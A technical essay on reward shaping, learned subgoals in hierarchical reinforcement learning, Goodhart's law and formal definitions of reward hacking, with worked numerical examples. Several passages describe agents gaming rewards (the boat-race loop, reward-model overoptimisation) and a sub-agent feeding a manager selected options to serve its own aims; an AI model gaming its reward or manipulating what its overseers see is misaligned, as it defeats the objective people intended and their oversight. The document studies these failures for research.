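For the delivery robot, let the potential Φ be the number of checkpoints at or behind its current position on the route. Moving from the first checkpoint to the second earns 1 and moving back loses 1, so shuttling between them now nets zero. A robot that goes straight to the destination gains 4 on the way and loses those 4 when the potential returns to zero at the end, so its return is the true reward of 10. A robot that shuttles until time runs out also loses whatever potential it has left, so its return is zero. Delaying a delivery to collect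 more checkpoints no longer helps, since early and late deliveries both earn 10.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it wasn't potential-based. That description is right if finishing the race is the true reward and the targets are extras. But OpenAI's agent learned from the game score, and adding a potential-based reward to that score would still have favored looping in the lagoon. To fix this, the designer would first have to replace the score with a reward for finishing, and could then add a potential that rises along the course.

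### Where the guarantee stops

Shaping can change the optimal policy if the potential is not zero when an episode ends, as Marek Grześ showed in a 2017 paper on shaping in episodic tasks. Suppose each checkpoint raises the delivery robot's potential by 3, and the designer resets the potential to zero after a delivery but not when time runs out. A robot that waits at the fourth checkpoint until the episode ends keeps 12, while one that delivers the parcel earns only 10. Waiting becomes the best policy even though every step used the correct formula. If the designer also resets the potential when time runs out, waiting earns nothing.

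The theorem also assumes that the agent continues to receive the true reward, because a potential can only guide an agent towards an objective already in its reward. Some workers in a hierarchy are rewarded only for reaching their subgoals. If such a worker received only *F*, the telescoping sum would give every policy the same return, and the worker would have no basis for choosing between them.

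Even when the best policy is safe, an agent may take a long time to find it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a potential has the same effect on several common learning methods as different starting estimates. Take one learner with shaping whose estimates start at zero, and another without shaping whose estimate for every action in a state *s* starts at Φ(*s*). After a first move that earns *r*, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

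$$r + [\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)] + \gamma \cdot 0 - 0$$

and the second in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

These numbers are equal, and Wiewiora shows that the two learners make identical updates throughout training. Shaping of this kind therefore gives the agent an initial guess, which is how Sutton and Barto thought such knowledge should be supplied. This saves time if the guess is good, but the agent has to unlearn a bad guess.

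The theorem leaves the choice of potential to the designer. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy, because all the shaped values would then be zero and the agent could judge a move by its immediate result. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues used estimates instead. In one test, an agent crossed a grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps remaining, and used minus that estimate as the potential. They also tried half that potential to see how a less accurate one would do. Both potentials sped up learning.

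Another test shows how to reward subgoals safely. The agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

where *n* is the number of flags collected and *t* is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If *t* is 40, the potential rises from −36 with no flags to −28 with one, so each flag earns 8 (ignoring discounting). The state records which flags the agent has, and it can't earn the 8 twice for the same flag. This assumes roughly equal distances between flags, so Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned version.

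Small differences in the potential can affect an agent while it is still learning. Suppose a robot is 10 steps from its goal, Φ is minus the distance, and γ is 0.99. Standing still earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, while stepping forward earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09. Even so, a robot that happens to stand still first receives a positive reward and may repeat that action before trying the other. Making Φ zero at that distance removes the reward for standing still. The optimal policy is the same for both potentials, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing between them.

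If the designer uses an estimate of value as a potential, the best policy stays the same because the agent is rewarded only for the change in value from one state to the next. Rewarding the agent with the value itself each time it visits a state can make a useful stopping place more attractive than the goal. Marklund and colleagues call this error conflation.

### When the true objective is a poor training reward

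Under the theorem's conditions, shaping preserves the policy an agent would choose with unlimited training. Real agents have limited training time and foresight, and often can't represent the best policy. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (a co-author of the textbook advice against rewarding subgoals) addressed these limits in papers from 2009 and 2010. A single reward usually both measures how well the agent has done and guides its learning. They argued that we should separate these two jobs because the best reward for one may not be the best for the other.

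Write *A*(*r*) for the agent that results from training on reward *r* with all its limitations, and *J* for its expected score on the true objective. The designer should choose

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; J(A(r))$$

from the available rewards. If the true reward is one of the candidates, the chosen reward can't do worse than the true one. An agent able to find the best policy would gain nothing from a different reward, but a limited agent might gain a lot.

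One experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) put an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. Eating relieved hunger for only one step, and the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Walking from one corner to the next takes at least five moves, so the chance of reaching the food before thirst returned was at best 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

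Singh and his co-authors tried many rewards that depended on hunger and thirst, trained an agent on each, and compared the scores. The best reward penalised thirst as well as hunger, even though thirst did not count towards the score. Rewarding the subgoal produced an agent that spent less time hungry than one that learned from hunger alone. The penalty for thirst helped because the agent had a limited lifetime in which to discover that drinking makes eating possible, and the penalty gave it feedback much sooner.

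Potential-based shaping might also speed up such an agent, but sometimes the agent needs a reward that changes the optimal policy. Suppose a delivery earns 10 and each step costs 0.1. A 20-step route passes an open stairwell and a 30-step route avoids it, so a robot that makes no mistakes earns 8 on the short route and 7 on the long one. Now suppose the robot keeps making occasional random moves, and these send it down the stairs on 20% of its trips past the stairwell, for a total score of −10. The short route is then worth only

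$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-10) = 4.4$$

Ordinary Q-learning would still rank the 20-step route higher, because it values each route as if the robot will choose the best action at every later step. A penalty of 2 for entering the stairwell passage lowers that estimate from 8 to 6, so the robot takes the long route and earns 7. No potential-based reward could bring about this change, because the shaping theorem guarantees that the 20-step route would stay optimal, even though this robot does better on the long one.

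*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), by Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis, studies agents with limited planning. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may find no reward within that range. Adding a reward for something it can reach in those few steps can compensate, and the best such reward depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

I find this argument convincing as a reason not to treat the shaping theorem as a rule for every agent.

 

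But it works only if the designer can train many agents and score each one on the true objective, and the resulting reward is specific to the agent tested. If an engineer later stops the robot's random moves, the stairwell penalty still sends it on the 30-step route, so the robot earns 7 per trip when it could safely earn 8. Krakovna and colleagues note that when a reward is flawed, a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. A reward tuned to a weak agent therefore needs retesting whenever the agent improves, whereas a potential-based reward keeps its guarantee.

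### Potentials over what the agent knows

Both approaches become harder to apply when designers reward exploration, because the reward then depends on the agent's past as well as its current state. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the game Pokémon Red that earned a reward whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from those it had already seen. The reward got the agent out of the starting room, but it then stayed near animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. After its developer raised the threshold for novelty, the agent explored the rest of the map.

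*BAMDP Shaping* (2024), by Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, extends the theory to such rewards by including the agent's knowledge in the state. A potential can then depend on what the agent has learned as well as where it is, and the reward for a discovery is the resulting change in potential. The sum of these rewards still telescopes, so if the potential starts at 0 and can never exceed 100, then without discounting the agent can earn at most 100 from discoveries, however long it watches the flowers. The designer still has to choose a potential that rises when the agent learns something useful. A count of unfamiliar screens would also rise when the agent watches the flowers.

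## Subgoals chosen by neural networks, 2017–2026

In the methods covered so far, a person decided what could count as a subgoal. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into blocks, Dietterich drew the task graph, and Ng and colleagues wrote a potential that counted flags. A robot that learns from camera images is not given a list of blocks or flags. Jürgen Schmidhuber had experimented in the early 1990s with neural networks that propose subgoals, and from 2017 several groups applied the idea to video games and simulated robots. The managers in these systems choose from a continuous range of subgoals, and some also learn how to represent them.

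### One cycle of a FeUdal Network

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues trained a manager and a worker on Atari games and on memory tasks in a three-dimensional world. At each step *t*, the manager condenses the screen into a list of numbers, *s*ₜ, and outputs a goal, *g*ₜ, which is the direction in which those numbers should change over the next *c* steps (10 in the experiments). The researchers did not specify what the directions should mean. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, many of them pointed to useful waypoints in the first room.

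The worker chooses its actions from the screen and the recent goals. Its reward for following them is

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i})$$

The cosine is 1 if the change in *s* since an earlier step points the same way as the goal set at that step, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose *s* has only two numbers and the goal is (1, 0). A change of (3, 4) earns 3/5 = 0.6, and so does a change of (0.3, 0.4), because this reward depends only on the direction of the change, not its length.

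The manager learns only from the environment's reward. Let *A*ₜ be the return the agent received minus the return the manager expected. The update to the manager's network, whose adjustable weights are θ, follows

$$\nabla g_t = A_t\,\nabla_\theta \cos(s_{t+c}-s_t,\; g_t(\theta))$$

The update turns the goal towards the direction the agent moved if the return was better than expected, and away from it if the return was worse. For example, if the manager pointed east and the agent drifted north-east and found a key, the manager will point slightly further north next time. The manager can learn where to go without working out which joystick movements got the agent there. This relies on the worker roughly following the manager's directions, which it may not do early in training.

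Vezhnevets and colleagues chose not to train both levels as one network, with the worker's errors adjusting the manager's goals, because the goals would then have become internal signals with no meaning of their own. But they relaxed Dayan and Hinton's rule of hiding the environment's reward from the worker. Their worker maximises a weighted sum of the environment's reward and the reward for following goals, so it can learn to depart from a bad direction if the environment's reward arrives often enough to show that the direction is bad.

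### Relabelling old subgoals

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced HIRO, a method for simulated robots. A HIRO subgoal is a desired change in the robot's state, such as a move of 5 metres east. *SHIRO* (2022), a later method based on it, gives the worker's reward as

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert$$

This is minus the distance between the target and the robot's new position, so distance counts here as well as direction.

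HIRO stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, which saves a lot of simulation. Each of the manager's records contains a state, a subgoal, the reward over the next few steps and the state that followed. These records go out of date as the worker improves. Suppose the manager once told a clumsy worker to move 5 metres east, and the worker moved only 2 and received no reward. The improved worker would cover all 5 metres and reach a door. Training on the old record would teach the manager that asking for 5 metres is useless.

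HIRO replaces the old subgoal with one that would make the current worker behave as the old worker did, perhaps "2 metres east" in this case. The record then correctly describes what would happen if the manager set that subgoal now.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports that correcting for the problem worked significantly better than ignoring it, but describes the correction as "still not perfect". *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared several kinds of relabelling on Ant Maze, in which a four-legged robot walks round a U-shaped corridor. Agents learned faster with relabelling than without it, and HIRO's version did better than hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the worker happened to reach as if it had been the subgoal.

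A manager with accurate records can still choose a bad subgoal. The worker may be unable to reach it, its description may omit something the task depends on, or the worker may reach it without getting any closer to the true objective.

### Subgoals the worker cannot reach

A network that generates subgoals can propose states that don't exist or that the agent can no longer reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied this in a small grid world where an agent must find a sword and a shield, avoid lava, and then defeat a monster. About 3% of the generator's proposals were states that could never occur, such as a grid with no agent in it. Another 5% or so were real states that the agent could no longer reach. For example, the agent can't drop the sword, so after picking it up, the agent can't return to a state without it.

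LEAP, one of the planners Zhao and colleagues tested, searches for a chain of subgoals that leads to the goal. If it drew five subgoals at random and only 8% of proposals were impossible, about 34% of its chains would contain at least one impossible subgoal (1 − 0.92⁵). It may do worse than that because it looks for the most promising chain, and an impossible state can look like an excellent shortcut. On a 12-by-12 grid, LEAP failed so often that they moved its experiment to an 8-by-8 grid to get results they could analyse.

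More training of the usual kind doesn't solve the problem. Agents often learn in hindsight which subgoals are reachable, using states they did reach, so they never see an impossible subgoal during training. Zhao and colleagues added a network that predicts how many steps a subgoal will take. Half its training examples pair a state with another from the same episode, a quarter use states from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter use the generator's own proposals. Each time the generator proposes an impossible subgoal, training raises the predicted number of steps for it, and the agent learns to reject it.

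In each of 20 runs, agents trained on 50 layouts for 1.5 million steps and were then tested on 80 new layouts. With the added network, both LEAP and a second planner, Skipper, chose impossible subgoals less often and succeeded more often on the new layouts. The grid was small enough to compute the exact reachability of every state for comparison, which is rarely possible in a robot's environment.

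Many subgoals are possible to reach but too hard for the current worker. In *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) measure this difficulty by dividing the worker's distance from the subgoal at the end of a subtask by its distance at the start. A worker that starts 10 metres away and finishes 3 metres away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 scored by a worker that starts 5 metres away and finishes 2 metres away. They argue that the manager and worker both need to adapt, because the agent can get stuck near its starting point if only the manager adapts, and the manager may keep setting subgoals that are out of reach if only the worker adapts.

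### Subgoals that leave something out

A subgoal representation is the rule that turns a full state into the terms the manager uses for subgoals. Suppose a delivery robot's representation records its position but not whether it is carrying the parcel. The manager can't set the subgoal "at the doorway with the parcel", and the worker gets full reward for reaching the doorway without it. Using the full state would avoid this, but if the state is a camera image, the manager would have to produce a whole target image.

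Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much return such omissions can cost. They note that learning the representation together with both levels, as FeUdal Networks do, often gives poor results because the manager can't express some of the subtasks it needs. They define the sub-optimality of a representation as

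$$\text{SubOpt} = \sup_{s}\,\bigl[V^{*}(s) - V^{\text{hier}}(s)\bigr]$$

Here *V*\* is the value of a state if the manager could order any behaviour for the next *c* steps, and *V*^hier is its value if the manager makes the best use of the behaviours its subgoals produce. The supremum is the largest loss over all states.

The simplest case has a new subgoal at every step. For each possible action, one looks for a subgoal that makes the worker do something with nearly the same effect. The remaining difference is the total variation distance between the two distributions of next states, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is never more than ε for any state and action, then

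$$\text{SubOpt} \le C\varepsilon, \qquad C = \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max}$$

where *R*max is the largest absolute reward. Only the effects have to match, so two actions that lead to the same place can share a subgoal. If subgoals last *c* steps, ε becomes a weighted average of the differences over those steps, and the constant simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{c})}\,R_{\max}$$

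With γ = 0.99, *c* = 10 and rewards between −1 and 1, *C* is about 2,070 and returns lie between −100 and 100. An error of 0.01 lowers the return by at most about 21, which is a useful guarantee. For an error of 0.1, the bound is 207, which rules nothing out because two returns can differ by at most 200.

The result assumes that rewards depend only on the state and that the manager uses its subgoals optimally. To derive a training objective from ε, Nachum and colleagues also assume that the worker fully optimises a slightly modified reward. The largest gap between theory and practice is probably that ε covers the worst case over all states, while the network minimises an average over stored experience. If the robot rarely carried a parcel during training, a representation that omits the parcel can have a low average error and still cause deliveries to fail.

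A single fixed subgoal representation may work badly for unfamiliar or random states. In *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore keep a probability distribution over many representations and update it as the agent explores. They report faster learning and better final performance than earlier methods, including in environments with added randomness.

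Luo and colleagues give a bound for a learned manager and worker, which may both be imperfect. It compares their return with that of the best manager and worker:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigl[(1+\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\pi_h}\Bigl(1+\frac{\pi_h^{*}}{\pi_h}\Bigr)\delta + 2\bigl(\rho + 2\gamma^{k}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here π*ₕ* and π*ₕ*\* are the probabilities that the learned and best managers give to a subgoal, δ is the largest difference between the learned and best workers' action probabilities, and *k* is the length of a subtask. The new quantity, ρ, is the worst reachability score in any subtask, and it penalizes subgoals that the worker fails to approach. The worker can reduce ρ by getting closer to the subgoal, and the manager can reduce it by choosing more feasible subgoals.

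This bound is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and 10-step subtasks, even a perfect agent, with δ and ρ both zero, has a bound of about 72,000 times the largest reward, although no two returns can differ by more than 200 times that reward. Subtasks would have to last about 600 steps before the bound fell below 200 times the largest reward. Luo and colleagues use the bound mainly to justify adding reachability to the training of both levels, a purpose it suits better.

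### Subgoals that are reached but do not help

That bound does not penalise useless subgoals. If the worker follows every subgoal perfectly, δ and ρ are zero whatever the subgoals are, so the same bound applies to a manager that sends the worker to dead ends as to one that sends it to the goal.

In the robot-arm experiments in *MGHRL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2019), as in the feudal scheme, the worker is rewarded for reaching a subgoal whether or not that subgoal helps with the task. Only the manager can learn that a subgoal is useless, and it has little evidence when the task rarely succeeds.

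In Ant Push, a standard test for these agents, a movable block stands between a four-legged robot and its goal. If the robot heads straight for the goal, it pushes the block into a position that permanently closes off the route. A subgoal straight ahead may be easy to reach, but by the intervention test it has decoupled from the true objective, because a worker that became better at reaching it would fail the task more often.

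Experiments with HRAC, a method that limits the manager to subgoals reachable within a fixed number of steps, suggest that reachable subgoals aren't enough. *S3* reports that HRAC never succeeded in five training runs on Ant Fall, where the robot has to push a block into a gap to bridge it. HRAC's subgoals pointed roughly towards the goal but followed no consistent plan for using the block.

This evidence is indirect, because we can't tell from a success rate whether the worker missed its subgoals or reached subgoals that didn't help with the task. The same is true of the 36% success rate that Fu and colleagues report for sliding a puck across a table. An experiment could distinguish these cases by recording how often the worker reached its subgoals and whether the final return was higher when it did.

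### Rewarding the manager for reliable subgoals

*S3* gives the manager an extra reward for choosing subgoals with predictable results. A network learns to predict the distribution of positions the worker could be in when the worker's time for a subgoal runs out. The manager's potential is minus a constant β times the total variance of that distribution, and the manager receives the change in potential in addition to the environment's reward. If the worker sometimes gets stuck in a narrow doorway but nearly always reaches a nearby junction, the extra reward steers the manager towards the junction.

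The experiments compared this method with HIRO and HRAC, using five runs of 5 million steps each. The table shows the average success rate with its standard error, both in percentage points.

| Task | *S3* | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4 ± 5.4 | 5.9 ± 5.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ant Push | 18.6 ± 10.7 | 13.4 ± 10.1 | 18.0 ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7 ± 2.4 | 79.0 ± 6.7 | 83.2 ± 3.9 |

The gain on Ant Fall is large, but the differences on the other two tasks are well within the margin of error. HRAC's average on Ant Push equals its standard error, which with five runs means that one run succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never did. Reliability probably helped most on Ant Fall because a badly placed block can't be recovered there, so the predictable subgoals are often the useful ones.

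But reliability is also a proxy for usefulness, and a manager could score well on it by choosing easy subgoals, the most predictable of which is often to stay put. Luo and colleagues' reachability score has the same weakness, since they define it as 0, the best possible value, when the subgoal is the worker's current position. Variance also doesn't measure whether the worker arrives at the right place, so a worker that always ends up in the same wrong corner counts as perfectly predictable.

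Penalising variance can also discourage a good choice. Chua and colleagues used a room with two equally good exits, where the best policy took a shortcut that led to either exit at random. Rewarding a manager for predictability would steer it away from that shortcut.

The main safeguard is a potential, which by the shaping theorem should leave the manager's best policy unchanged. That protection depends on setting the potential to zero when an episode ends, but the published algorithm calculates it there the same way as at any other decision.

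Suppose β is 0.2 and the manager has one decision left. A subgoal beyond the doorway has a 60% chance of earning a final reward of 1, but its variance is 4, so the manager subtracts a penalty of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and values it at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The junction earns nothing and has no variance, so its value is 0 and the manager chooses it. With the reset, the manager would choose the subgoal beyond the doorway. A smaller β would also avoid this mistake.

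Even with a correct reset, the manager may avoid doorways during training, so the worker gets little practice with them and they remain unreliable. The experiments offer some evidence against this. On Ant Push, the worker's predicted positions moved towards its subgoals during training instead of collapsing around its starting point. On Ant Fall, the manager concentrated its subgoals around the bridge, the risky part of the task. A more demanding test would include a necessary subgoal that stays unreliable however long the worker trains, and vary β to see when the manager stops choosing it.

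### How much do the chosen subgoals matter?

Hierarchical agents can do well even if their managers often choose poor subgoals. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined why, using four tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates or pushes blocks. The hierarchical agent HIRO did well on these tasks, while non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress.

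They first tested whether it is easier to learn from subgoals than from individual joint movements. Alongside the hierarchical agent, they trained a "shadow" agent with no hierarchy, which took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. When the shadow agent also learned from rewards added up over three steps, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. An ordinary agent without the borrowed experience failed even with the three-step rewards. The hierarchy therefore helped mainly through the experience it collected.

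They then tried to collect equally good experience without a manager. One method alternates between two agents, one trained on the environment's reward and the other trained to reach randomly chosen goals. It matched the hierarchical agent on every task except Ant Block Maze. Another method switches at random between five agents that all learn from the environment's reward, and it fell short of the hierarchical agent only on Ant Push. In both methods, staying with one agent for several steps usually worked better than switching at every step.

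Random goals can therefore help an agent learn even if most of them lead nowhere useful, because pursuing them takes it to places it would not otherwise visit. This also suggests that designers can limit decoupling by using subgoals to gather experience and then relying on a policy trained directly on the environment's reward, since that policy is not rewarded for pursuing a subgoal that has stopped helping.

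Nachum and colleagues caution that they tested only a few kinds of hierarchy and didn't examine transfer to new tasks. In a later survey, Klissarov and colleagues describe a broader range of benefits, including planning, because a model that predicts the result of a whole skill needs fewer predictions to cover a long task and so accumulates less error. They add that discovering subgoals takes computation and experience, which an agent may make up for only by using the subgoals for long enough.

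Fu and colleagues' experiments give some evidence on transfer. They trained agents on 50 versions of each robot-arm task and tested them on 10 new ones. The hierarchical agent succeeded 76% of the time at pushing a box and 92% at picking one up. An agent without a hierarchy, which had the same sparse rewards and also learned from hindsight, succeeded 15% and 47% of the time. With frequent rewards instead, it reached 61% and 98%. The comparison had no shadow agent, so better exploration may explain part of the hierarchical agent's advantage here too.

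## How optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and its objective, 2018–2026

A manager favours subgoals that have gone with high returns in the past. Optimisation can break that link even if the manager's records are accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways this can happen:

- regressional: the search for a high score also selects for lucky errors;
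- extremal: the search reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds;
- causal: acting on the proxy bypasses whatever connected it to the goal;
- adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

These often occur together, but they need different remedies, and they don't all make the true return fall.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

Suppose a manager estimates how much each possible subgoal would add to the true return and picks the one with the highest estimate. The simplest model of the regressional case writes the estimate as

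$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

where *G* is the subgoal's true value and ε is random error. The winner probably has a high value, but it probably also has a lucky error, so it will tend to disappoint.

As an illustration, assume that *G* and ε are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and equal variance. Nothing then distinguishes the two parts of the sum, so on average each accounts for half of it, and a subgoal estimated at 4 is worth 2. If a second level passes the estimate on with another independent error of the same variance, the true value is one of three equal parts. After *k* such layers,

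$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M_k = m] = \frac{m}{k+1}$$

The table shows the average result when the manager picks the best-looking of 100 subgoals whose true values have a standard deviation of 1.

| Layers of error | Estimated gain | True gain | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | all |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 1/4 |

The share falls quickly partly because each layer inflates the estimate. The true gain falls only in proportion to 1/√(*k* + 1), so three layers still leave half the gain that perfect estimates would give. Searching more subgoals also still helps. With one layer of error, the best-looking of 1,000 subgoals is worth 2.29 on average, compared with 1.77 for the best-looking of 100. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but on these assumptions it makes results fall short of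 estimates without breaking the link between proxy and objective.

Real hierarchies won't match these figures exactly. A level that averages over many runs adds less error, and levels trained on the same data may make the same mistakes rather than independent ones.

### Estimates outside their usual range

A manager's estimate of a subgoal's return may be good for ordinary subgoals and badly wrong for unusual ones, which are the ones a hard search finds. This can happen when the manager fits a simple relationship to a narrow range of data. Suppose a robot that passes through a doorway at *v* metres per second earns a return of 10*v* − 2*v*². Up to 0.5 metres per second, this differs from 10*v* by at most 0.5, so a manager with data only from slow runs may learn that the return is 10*v* and that faster is always better. At 5 metres per second, it would expect a return of 50, but the robot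 would earn 0.

The relationship between a proxy and its objective can also change at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Suppose a manager's estimates are perfect except for one subgoal in 1,000, where a faulty sensor reports 50 whatever the true value. As the manager chooses from more subgoals, the average true gain rises from 1.5 with 10 subgoals to 2.3 with 100, then falls to 1.2 with 1,000. With 10,000 it is almost nothing, because the highest estimate is nearly always a faulty reading.

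Random errors can have a similar effect if very large ones are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied training on a learned reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the errors are light-tailed (very large ones are extremely rare), loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but warn that future sources of reward may not be.

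In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on related results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka for particular families of distributions. In those results, more optimisation keeps helping if the true value has a heavier tail than the error, but it becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail becomes relatively heavier. Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along any dimension the proxy ignores and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Not knowing the breaking point is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which case applies. Kwa and colleagues' measurements are some evidence for the milder case, at least in the models they tested.

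### When the agent acts on the subgoal

So far the manager has only chosen among subgoals with fixed values. Pursuing a subgoal also changes the world, which can change how the subgoal relates to success. In most of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal diagrams, the goal comes before the measure, as learning comes before a test score. A subgoal comes before the success it should bring about, so the diagrams need adapting.

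Suppose a delivery robot can stop at a front desk on its way to an office, and records show that robots that stop there deliver more often. The desk may hand out a key to the office:

desk → key → delivery

Suppose robots with the key deliver 80% of the time, and robots without it deliver only when somebody happens to be holding the door, which is 10% of the time. If the robots are otherwise alike, sending one to the desk for the key raises its chance of delivering from 10% to 80%. The subgoal passes the intervention test, so it makes sense to reward it.

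Alternatively, the office may be unlocked and the desk useless, with a full battery behind both the stop and the delivery:

desk ← full battery → delivery

Suppose half the robots start with a full battery. These stop at the desk 90% of the time and deliver 90% of the time. The others do each 10% of the time, and for a given battery level, stopping and delivering are independent. Of the robots that stop, 90% have a full battery, so 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them deliver. Of those that don't stop, 18% deliver. But sending a robot to the desk doesn't charge its battery, so half the robots deliver whether we send them all to the desk or keep them all away. The intervention test therefore gives zero, or a negative number if the detour drains the battery.

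In the last case, the desk used to hand out a working key, but someone has changed the lock:

desk → key ↛ delivery

A robot can still collect the key, but it now delivers only if it finds the door held open. That happens 10% of the time with or without the key, so the test gives zero here too.

| Diagram | Deliveries in old records (stopped / didn't) | Deliveries when we decide (stops / doesn't) |
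|---|---|---|
| desk → key → delivery | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% |
| desk ← full battery → delivery | 82% / 18% | 50% / 50% |
| desk → key ↛ delivery | 80% / 10% | 10% / 10% |

The old records look much the same in all three cases. New records would show the effect of the changed lock, because robots that stop at the desk would no longer do better, but they wouldn't show that the battery is responsible for the correlation, which lasts as long as robots with full batteries are the ones that stop. To find out, the designer has to choose at random which robots go to the desk.

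A subgoal that shares a cause with the goal can still be useful evidence. Someone with an urgent parcel is better off choosing a robot that usually stops at the desk, because it probably has a full battery. But training robots to stop there is a mistake. If the designer charges every battery instead, deliveries rise to 90%, and desk visits no longer help predict which robot will deliver.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers may tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. If it does, optimisation produces longer answers that are no better. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simple version of the problem, in which an agent can alter a variable that would otherwise predict its reward.

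An agent's actions can also stop a proxy from leading to success, even when the original relationship between them was understood correctly. The robot might trigger the desk's sensor from the corridor without going in for the key. In Ant Push, a robot that heads straight for its goal pushes a block into the only route. The damage may also build up slowly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's wind farm example, a map of wind speeds may correctly show where to put the first few windmills, but a large number of windmills slow the wind they depend on.

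### When another agent exploits the proxy

The adversarial case includes the rat catchers who bred rats for their tails. The city had treated the supply of rats as fixed, but its reward gave people a reason to increase that supply. A worker rewarded for reaching subgoals is in a similar position, because its reward differs from the manager's. Through trial and error, it can find an easier way to trigger the reward without intending any harm.

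Another agent can exploit a proxy by choosing what the manager sees. Suppose a sub-agent submits candidate routes, and the manager picks the one with the highest estimate. If the sub-agent gains from routes that pass a certain shop, it can submit such routes that the manager overestimates. The manager then serves the sub-agent's purpose without knowing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not consider such manipulation because its models weren't capable of it, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

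### Can a proxy be safe for every policy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could never make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A change of policy can then raise the proxy return while lowering the true one. Ties do no harm.

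In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only choose whether or not to clean each room, because no plan then scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

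This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic with probability 0.5 raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average value to the owner from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy return.

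The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose at random, at the start of a run, whether to follow the best policy or the worst one throughout. Suppose some other policy has the same true return as choosing the best policy 40% of the time, but the same proxy return as choosing it 60% of the time. Choosing the best policy 50% of the time then gives a higher true return than that other policy but a lower proxy return, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies the same way.

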